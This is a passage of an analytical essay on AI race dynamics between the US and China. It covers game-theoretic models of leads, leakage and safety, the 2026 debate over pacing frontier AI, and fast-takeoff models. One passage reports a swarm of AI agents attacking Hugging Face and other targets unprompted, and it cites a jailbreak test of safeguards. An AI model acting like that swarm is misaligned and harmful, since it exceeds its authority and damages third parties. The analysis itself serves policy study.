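If V is 80 and the leader is four times as strong, each side spends 12.8. If they are equally strong, each spends 20. Suppose they became equal because the follower copied the leader. Copying also reduces V, because the loser ends up with more. If V falls to 40, each side spends 10, which is less than the original 12.8. If V falls only to 60, each spends 15, and the race is more intense than before. In this example, copying has to reduce V by more than 36% for effort to fall.

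Economists have found a similar pattern in models of competing companies. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied industries in which a company must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. Companies that are level have the most reason to innovate, because a single step puts them ahead of an equal competitor. A little imitation almost always speeds up progress because it brings companies level more often, but a lot of imitation slows it because innovating is no longer profitable. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987) that easy imitation can turn a race into a waiting game, in which each company would rather let the other go first.

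Nobody in late 2026 is waiting for a rival to build the next frontier model, so AI is clearly not at that extreme. But these race models measure intensity by spending, whereas the main worry about AI is that developers will give up safety to go faster.

### What a narrow lead does to safety

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

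Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has to set its own safety lower by Δ to overtake, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if es is greater than Δ, so the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to try. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI is safe only 30% of the time. Doubling the lead to 0.6 raises this to 60%.

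In the formula, a narrower lead lowers Δ, which makes the race more dangerous. Leakage lowers e, because a loser that still gets much of the benefit has less to lose, and this makes the race safer. If copying halves both Δ and e, safety doesn't change. Copying makes the race more dangerous when it shrinks Δ by a larger proportion than e.

That may well describe AI in 2026. Copying brings a follower's models closer to the leader's but doesn't supply chips, so a country that loses the race could still have far fewer AI systems at work. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's abilities. Public benchmarks, which show everyone how close the race is, could therefore do some harm.

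In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different answer by letting competitors wait. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At any point, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. The technology is safe at the highest level of knowledge, which gives states a reason to wait.

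They found that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one if the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is too weak to win even by taking risks. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard could win by taking risks, the lopsided race is more dangerous.

A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose each side's payoff is -1 for a disaster and -0.6 for losing the race, and a hasty deployment has a 50% chance of ending the race, by victory or by disaster. A laggard that otherwise expects to lose will accept up to a 30% chance of disaster. A state level with its rival has an even chance of winning if it waits, so it will accept only up to 15%. It also knows more about the technology than the laggard, so it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

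In 2026, China looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. If China and the leader are hostile enough, a Chinese government that is months behind might take greater risks than one that had caught up. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the danger.

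The two models disagree mainly because the teams in Armstrong's model cannot wait for a safer version. A short lead should do less harm if each side believes that AI will become safer with time and that the other will wait.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applied this reasoning to publication. If developers share their science and code, a small group is less likely to keep the benefits of AI to itself. But openness also tends to bring competitors closer together, so a leader that stops to make its system safe is more likely to lose its place. If a developer's lead shrinks from six months to two weeks, it can spend at most two weeks on extra testing and still finish first. Bostrom was more favorable to openness about safety methods and project goals, which gives rivals less help with capabilities.

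Stafford and colleagues add that a developer whose advantage is about to leak has a reason to use it quickly, before doing so is safe. Leakage therefore makes being first less valuable in the long run but can make the first few months more dangerous.

### RAND's payoff table

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries would sprint. In their RAND model, each country either moves at a normal pace or sprints, which means going faster and putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, its benefit from the technology as it spreads. If both move at the same pace, they have an equal chance of being first. If only one sprints, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either sprints, both lose c, the expected harm from the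 extra risk.

Sprinting against a cautious rival pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

A sprint shifts the odds by 0.5 − x, and this shift is probably largest in a close race. Leakage reduces the first-mover advantage, A − B. The table uses invented values, with x at 0.2 and c at 15. In the right-hand column, leakage moves 20 from the winner to the loser.

| What the countries do | Little leakage (A = 100, B = 20) | More leakage (A = 80, B = 40) |
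|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one sprints | 69 for the sprinter, 21 for the other | 57 for the sprinter, 33 for the other |
| Both sprint | 45 each | 45 each |

With little leakage, a country does better by sprinting whatever its rival does. It gets 69 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 45 rather than 21 if the rival sprints. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sprint and get 45 when they would each get 60 if both held back.

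With more leakage, a country that sprints alone gets only 57, so it should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. At these values of x and c, restraint becomes stable once the first-mover advantage falls below 50.

But a country that expects its rival to sprint should still sprint, because its payoff is 45 if it sprints and 33 if it holds back. In this model, a second sprinter adds no risk beyond what the first creates, so mutual sprinting remains stable as long as being first is worth more than being second. Leakage makes restraint possible, but it doesn't make sprinting pointless for a country that distrusts its rival.

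The model also shows how much trust restraint requires. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the right-hand column, that threshold is 80%. If leakage reduced A to 70 and raised B to 50, the threshold would fall to 40%. Verification is therefore valuable, as Abraham and colleagues emphasize, and with more leakage, even fairly poor verification might be enough.

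Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two sprinters might cause more risk than one, which would change the result. Suppose the risk lowers each country's payoff by 30 instead of 15 when both sprint. In the right-hand column, both would get 30 from a joint sprint, while a country that held back as its rival sprinted would get 33. Holding back would be best whatever the rival did. In the left-hand column, sprinting would still be the better response to a sprinting rival, with a payoff of 30 rather than 21. So leakage can make sprinting irrational even against a sprinting rival, but only if the second sprinter adds enough risk.

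In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then last even with little leakage, if a steady pace earns more from ordinary AI than sprinting does. A country that sprints alone in the left-hand column gains 9. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is worthwhile when a steady pace earns more than 1 extra per round. If the chance is 50%, the extra earnings have to exceed 9 per round. So restraint is harder to maintain when AGI seems near, as it did to many people in the industry by late 2026.

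### The dispute over pacing

In 2026, several AI industry leaders said they wanted to go slower. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favorably.

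Amodei gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He wanted to put independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research.

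On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves AI. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

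The difference between 14 days and 90 fits the closeness effect. A company with a lead like the 16 days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can wait 14 days alone and stay ahead, but waiting 90 days might put it well behind. It can still do other research while it waits, so the actual loss is probably smaller. Even so, a company has a strong reason to want a law that makes its competitors wait too.

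Karpf is suspicious of this because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader benefits from a slower race if everyone keeps their current places. But that doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies Karpf describes as behind, welcomed the idea. They may have worried about the shared risk or expected nothing to come of the idea.

Extra time for safety research may also do less good than Amodei hopes. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, both states avoid deploying their most powerful version when it has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below 17%, they always deploy it. Safety research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is an argument for combining pacing with deployment rules, since partial progress on safety might otherwise encourage companies to release more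 dangerous systems.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

The answer depends mostly on how fast China could advance without American models and ideas to copy. Suppose the United States leads by six months and, at full speed, would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months. China would then need 18 months to reach that level at the American speed. If it could work at only half that speed on its own, as the estimates discussed earlier suggest, it would need 36 months, so the United States could take up to 24 months longer than planned and still get there first. That extra time would fall to 15 months if China could work at two thirds of the American speed, and to six months if it could work at the full American speed.

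Amodei's extra year or two is therefore about what the current lead would allow, if China depends on American help as much as those estimates imply. This assumes China can't copy new American models released during the slowdown. If it can, it will catch up sooner, though it can't overtake the US by copying alone.

Parrack's argument that America can pace itself without much risk depends on the race being less close than it looks. He expects America's much larger supply of computing power to protect its position even if it gives up some of its lead in models. He also thinks a steady pace may be little or no slower than sprinting, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. In RAND's terms, a sprint with this many setbacks hardly shifts the odds. If x were 0.4 rather than 0.2, the expected gain from sprinting in the left-hand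 column would fall from 24 to 8, well below the cost of 15, and restraint would be stable even with little leakage.

Leakage plays no helpful part in Parrack's argument, and he wants to use some of the extra time to reduce it through better security.

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) also denies that the race is close and argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread its capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The United States was ahead, but the false belief encouraged it to build more. A leader that wrongly thinks its rival is close has the same reason to sprint as one whose rival really is close.

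Anthropic accepted in its May policy paper that the race was close, but wanted a longer American lead. It argued that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure one of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese laboratories stay close behind, it argued, American companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly argues that a longer lead would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage.

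Anthropic also points to weaker safety practices in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a CAISI test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence fits the idea that followers cut corners, but it doesn't show that being behind is the cause, because Chinese companies might be just as careless if they were ahead.

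The race models give Anthropic's plan mixed support. Armstrong's formula favors it. If Δ is proportional to the lead in months, extending the lead from 6 months to 18 triples Δ. Ending the copying would also raise e, but e can't exceed 1, so the leader could take more safety precautions unless leakage had been keeping e below one third. Stafford and colleagues give more reason for concern. In their model, a longer lead is safer only if China becomes too weak to gamble or isn't hostile enough to want to. If China remains capable and expects to lose, it may gamble more. Nobody knows which of these outcomes a lag of 12 to 24 months would produce. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and the lack of an answer is a large gap in Anthropic's case.

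A lead over China also does nothing for safety unless American companies are willing to use it to slow down. A laboratory whose nearest competitor is another American company a few weeks behind will still be under pressure to hurry, even if China is two years behind. Anthropic's plan for a longer lead therefore needs something like the agreement among American companies that Amodei proposed four months later.

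### Would China accept second place?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should therefore be ready to throttle China's AI development, and use that threat to get a deal that binds both sides.

RAND's model can be adapted to test this. Under a deal that fixes the United States in first place, China gets the second-place payoff, B, and neither country bears the extra risk of sprinting. Without a deal, both countries sprint. China then has a chance y of getting the first-place payoff, A, but the extra risk lowers its payoff by c. It should accept second place if y(A − B) < c. If the first-mover advantage (A − B) is 80 and c is 15, China should accept only if its chance of coming first is below about 19%. If leakage reduces the advantage to 40,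 it should accept if that chance is below 37.5%.

So Salib is right if China thinks it has a decent chance of winning and expects the loser to get little. The closeness effect makes second place harder to accept, and the leakage effect makes it easier. Throttling would lower China's chance of winning, which favors a deal. But if throttling worked by stopping China from copying American AI, it would also make second place worse. If it cut China's chance from 30% to 15% but doubled the first-mover advantage, it would not make a deal more attractive to China.

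Salib's approach also requires the United States to give up the threat once it has a deal. Amodei instead wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls in place. China might reasonably see this as a request to slow down and stay behind.

Any deal would also need a way to check compliance. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other was developing AI.

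### Does the winner of a sprint gain a decisive advantage?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rely on leakage more than anyone else in this dispute. They argue that the usual case for sprinting assumes that arriving first provides a decisive strategic advantage, which it may not. If AI improves through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would need to be far ahead, which is hard because catching up costs less than advancing the frontier, and because rivals can distil or steal the leader's models and sabotage its projects.

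They add that sprinting makes safety research less effective. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI for faults, or use it to help with safety work, before a more capable one replaces it.

Sabotage is an odd reason for calm, because it is one of the dangers that make racing frightening. The argument from theft is better, but it depends on companies' security staying poor. A leader that protected its weights and kept its best models private would have a better chance of getting far ahead.

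The best reply is that a lead in computing power may widen on its own. Anthropic expects extra chips to help research more as AI does more of the work. A rival that relied on theft would still lack those chips, so it might fall behind even if it stole repeatedly.

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) makes an extreme version of this reply, arguing against any slowdown. It quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who thinks a country could lose its lead in self-improving AI and never recover it. During the Cold War, by contrast, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more.

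Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. They agree that a leader could get far ahead if each AI system finds more efficient ways to train the next and the gains don't soon shrink, but they leave open whether that will happen.

If it did, leakage would no longer do much to discourage a sprint. With a first-mover advantage of 1,000 instead of 80, sprinting alone would be worthwhile in RAND's model unless the cost exceeded 300. But Thiessen's conclusion wouldn't necessarily follow. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the cost as independent but note that a larger prize may come with a larger cost. AI that improved itself fast enough to make a lead permanent would also leave its developers less time to test each new version, so the risk of sprinting would rise with the reward.

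## Could a fast takeoff make a brief lead permanent?

If AI begins to do the research that produces better AI, years of progress could happen in months, which people in the field call a fast takeoff. A developer six months ahead when this begins might end up with far more capable systems than its rivals, and then use them to keep those rivals from ever catching up. The reasons for staying calm about a short lead mostly assume steady progress, so this possibility weakens them. A fast takeoff is the main reason that q, the chance of a permanent advantage in the strike inequality, could be large.

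### Bostrom, Christiano and Kokotajlo

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued from a comparison between the length of a takeoff and the lag between the first project and the second. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together and none gets far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome, and that is the case that matters when the lag is four to eight months.

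Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve further. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for smoother progress in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, he argued, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy. His test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which still means growth of about 19% a year. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a reader's notes on the debate, suggests that Christiano and his critics may not disagree much about how fast the takeoff goes. On this reading, he doubts that one project would dominate,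 since the runners-up would have AI nearly as capable as the leader's and could fight back.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even gradual AI progress could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, described the usual view that growth will be continuous, trade and theft will spread it among many projects, and coalitions will form against the leader. He imagined a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A 3-year lead at 10 times the speed, or a lead of about four months at 100 times, equals 30 years of ordinary progress. He argued from historical cases that technological leads of this size had let some states dominate others.

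He later decided that the argument had a serious flaw and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The arithmetic is fragile because it depends on the leader keeping its lead in calendar time while everything else speeds up. If copying and theft also became ten times faster, the lead would shrink to a tenth of its length, cancelling the tenfold increase in the value of each month.

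### How a constant lag hides a growing gap

A small model shows what is at stake. Let the leader's capability grow by g units a month, and let a follower that does no research of its own close a fraction d of the capability gap each month. The gap G then changes at the rate

dG/dt = g − dG.

The gap stops changing when dG equals g, so it settles at g/d. Both sides then advance at g, and the follower needs (g/d)/g = 1/d months to reach where the leader is now. The leader's speed cancels out, so the lag depends only on how fast the follower copies.

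With d = 1/6, the lag is six months however fast the leader moves. The gap is 0.6 units if the leader moves at 0.1 units a month, and 6 units if it moves at 1 unit a month. Suppose each unit doubles the amount of useful work an AI system can do. The leader's systems would then do about 1.5 times as much as the follower's in the slow case and 64 times as much in the fast one.

The change from slow to fast progress is even more misleading. The table follows a leader that has long moved at 0.1 units a month and suddenly speeds up to 1. It shows the backward-looking lag, which most published estimates use.

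| Months after the speed-up | Capability gap | Backward-looking lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 24 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

After a little over two months, the lag falls to its minimum of 2.3 months, but by then the gap has nearly quadrupled. The lag shrinks because the follower has more to copy, so it quickly makes the progress that the leader made slowly before the speed-up. Someone watching only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

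This effect depends on the follower copying a fixed share of the gap. If the follower instead reproduced every advance exactly six months later, its lag would stay constant and the gap would still grow to 6 units. If the leader kept accelerating, the gap would never settle. For example, if the leader's speed doubled every six months, the gap would also double every six months, while the lag of a follower copying a fixed share would settle at about 4.6 months.

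Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models may already show something like this. Open models lagged by four months, but the gap equaled nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate.

### Adding the follower's own research

Real followers also do their own research, which Gan (2026) adds to the equation in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, was studying how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI, but the same equation describes a race. If the follower's research moves it forward by *a* units per month, the gap settles at (*g* − *a*)/*d*.

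Suppose the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's, as some of the estimates discussed earlier imply. With g = 1 and d = 1/6, the gap settles at 3 units and the lag at three months. If better security halves d to 1/12, the gap and the lag both double. If copying stops completely, the gap keeps growing by half a unit every month for as long as the leader stays faster.

In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI improves. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. The first half takes about 15 months and the second about 3, because by the end research is ten times as productive with the same computing power.

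The follower starts six months behind, a gap of 0.06. It closes 10.6% of the gap each month by copying. Its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace when both have equally capable AI. The table below shows the equation's solutions with these values, and then with less copying. The last column assumes that the leader stops at 1.

| Copying | Follower's level when the leader reaches 1 | Capability gap | Lag at that point | Extra time the follower needs to reach 1 |
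|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's value | 0.36 | 0.64 | Just under 5 months | 9–10 months |
| Half of it | 0.22 | 0.78 | About 8 months | About 14 months |
| None | −0.01 | 1.01 | 19 months | 31 months |

In the first row, the lag falls by about a month during the takeoff, but the gap becomes eleven times as large. In the last row, the follower has not reached the takeoff's starting point when the leader finishes.

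None of these leads is permanent, though. Even a follower that can't copy anything reaches the same level 31 months later. To make the lead last, the leader has to use those months to stop its rival from catching up, for example by disarming it, taking control of the rival's chips or persuading it to give up. So the question in a fast takeoff is how much the leader can do with a very large but temporary lead, rather than how long the lead lasts.

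The values are illustrative. Gan takes the length of the takeoff, the six-month lag and the follower's catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the model can't confirm them. The 13% figure also seems low. It is based on the assumption that a follower can keep copying a leader that has halted and would still need 12 months to catch up. A follower with faster research of its own would do much better. Gan finds that a follower six months behind a halted leader, with the same research capacity, could catch up in 4.4 months without any copying.

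### What decides whether AI research speeds itself up

Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether this feedback loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

Economists who study innovation often summarize this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research done per month, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

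Research also needs experiments, which require chips. If thinking and experiments matter equally, doubling the thinking alone multiplies research output by only √2, a 41% increase. The threshold for acceleration then rises from r = 1 to r = 2. The table shows how long ten doublings of software efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, would take if the first takes three months. At a constant pace, they would take 30 months.

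| r | Research needs only AI labor | Research needs labor and experiments equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 years | Over 170 years |
| 1.2 | 19 months | Nearly 9 years |
| 2 | 10 months | 30 months |

The right-hand column is too pessimistic because companies keep buying chips, and more efficient training lets them run more experiments on the chips they have. But the best way to train a small model is sometimes not the best way to train a large one, so developers can't rely on small-scale tests alone. The answer probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two columns. A small difference in r determines whether progress explodes or slows down, and nobody has measured r well.

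In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much AI progress would speed up once AI can fully automate AI research. They vary the initial speed-up, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Both figures count only gains from software.

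If AI made three years' worth of progress in one year, a follower that stayed six months behind would end up a year and a half behind, measured at the old pace. If it made ten years' worth, the follower would be five years behind. A gap of a year and a half would be bad for a great power but probably survivable. A five-year gap could be much worse, but it is less likely, and the estimates are guesses based on uncertain inputs.

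### What METR found at Anthropic

Expectations about when this loop might start have changed quickly. In August 2025, METR projected in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, that AI agents would match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. By the autumn of 2026, METR was looking for evidence of the loop inside a company.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About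 Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, so the speed-up may not carry over to messier work. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

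METR took no payment and has little obvious reason to exaggerate. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labor would have to increase to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently algorithms use it. If growth in computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times, to double the overall pace. If experiments matter as much as labor,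 labor has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The agreement between these figures is only weak evidence for Cotra's model. People are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and the model's inputs allow almost any answer between 4 and 12.

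The calculation weakens the case for an explosion, because if a tenfold increase in labor only doubles progress, experiments and harder problems are already absorbing most of the gain. But AI's contribution to labor is growing fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the feedback loop.

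The assessment measures one leader's pace but no follower's, so it isn't enough to determine the size of the lead. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled and Chinese developers stay six months behind, the capability gap doubles too. At the older rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lead equaled 7 points. At 1.9 times that rate, it would equal about 13.

### Is it AI, or a late gain from reasoning training?

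The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time speed-up like an earlier one at OpenAI, rather than a result of AI assistance. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores also sped up once, by about the same factor, in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, so it would be an odd coincidence if AI assistance had caused such a similar one at Anthropic.

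Epoch AI's own analysis gives this some support. Three of the four capability measures it examined sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up, possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. A jump in benchmark scores can therefore reflect a change in training more than a general increase in research speed.

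The two explanations have opposite implications for leads. If a known training method caused the speed-up, other developers can adopt it, and Chinese developers largely have, starting with DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's acceleration would then come from adopting another company's method about a year late. But if the speed-up came from AI doing research inside the company, the company with the best private models benefits first, and other developers can't simply read about it in a paper.

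METR's evidence that AI was responsible for the acceleration is mostly in the redacted part. METR also thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025, when nostalgebraist says the break occurred. So METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right, with reasoning training starting the acceleration and AI assistance sustaining it. The next year of data should help distinguish the two causes, because a one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic's pace roughly constant, while a feedback loop would keep raising it.

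### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

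That does not mean that AI research at OpenAI became seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models still became much more capable in that time. The starting rate is so low because pretraining at OpenAI had stalled, so any recovery looks large by comparison.

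The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This can hide large differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress at Epoch's usual rate.

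In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the jump has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. During those two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply all the improvements human researchers had saved up, then use computing power that had been waiting for them. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until someone shows otherwise.

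That explanation seems right as a default. It fits the timing of the break and explains why the earlier line is so flat. If it is right, the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas Mowshowitz expects the acceleration to continue. There may also be a measurement problem, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it concedes that the test data are limited. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

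Nobody has published a Chinese model's loss on the same data, so the figures don't directly measure the lag. They do show how suddenly a leader's pace can change. A follower planning in 2025 from OpenAI's pretraining record would have expected almost no progress, and would have been badly wrong within months.

### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

On 10 November the AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to make a forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, and so calculated that AI was speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7. They wrote that this put reality five months ahead of their "AI 2027" scenario.

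They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

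The forecast rests heavily on METR's estimate, so it isn't separate evidence. If nostalgebraist is right about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, its predicted date is too early. The group published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though it thought these were unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Cotra reached an even earlier date with a simple extrapolation that she called naive, in which compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

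Even taken at face value, the forecast gives a date for the leader but not the size of its lead. In Bostrom's terms, it doesn't give the length of the takeoff relative to the lag. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in mid-2027 and the leader needed another two years to reach systems far beyond human ability, a follower six months behind would start the same process well before the leader finished. If the leader needed only three months, it would finish before the follower started.

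### Do diminishing returns rescue the follower?

Any takeoff ends eventually, because physics limits how much intelligence anyone can get from a given number of chips. When the leader slows down, the follower closes in, which takes 9 to 10 months in Gan's scenario if copying continues. Because of these diminishing returns, speed alone is unlikely to give anyone a permanent lead.

Diminishing returns may set in too late to help the follower. If they set in when AI is only modestly better than the best human scientists, the leader never has an overwhelming gap to exploit. But if they set in only after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the leader will already have had months with vastly better systems. People who cite diminishing returns usually have the first case in mind, but the evidence from Anthropic doesn't yet show which case is correct.

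### Followers can use AI for research too

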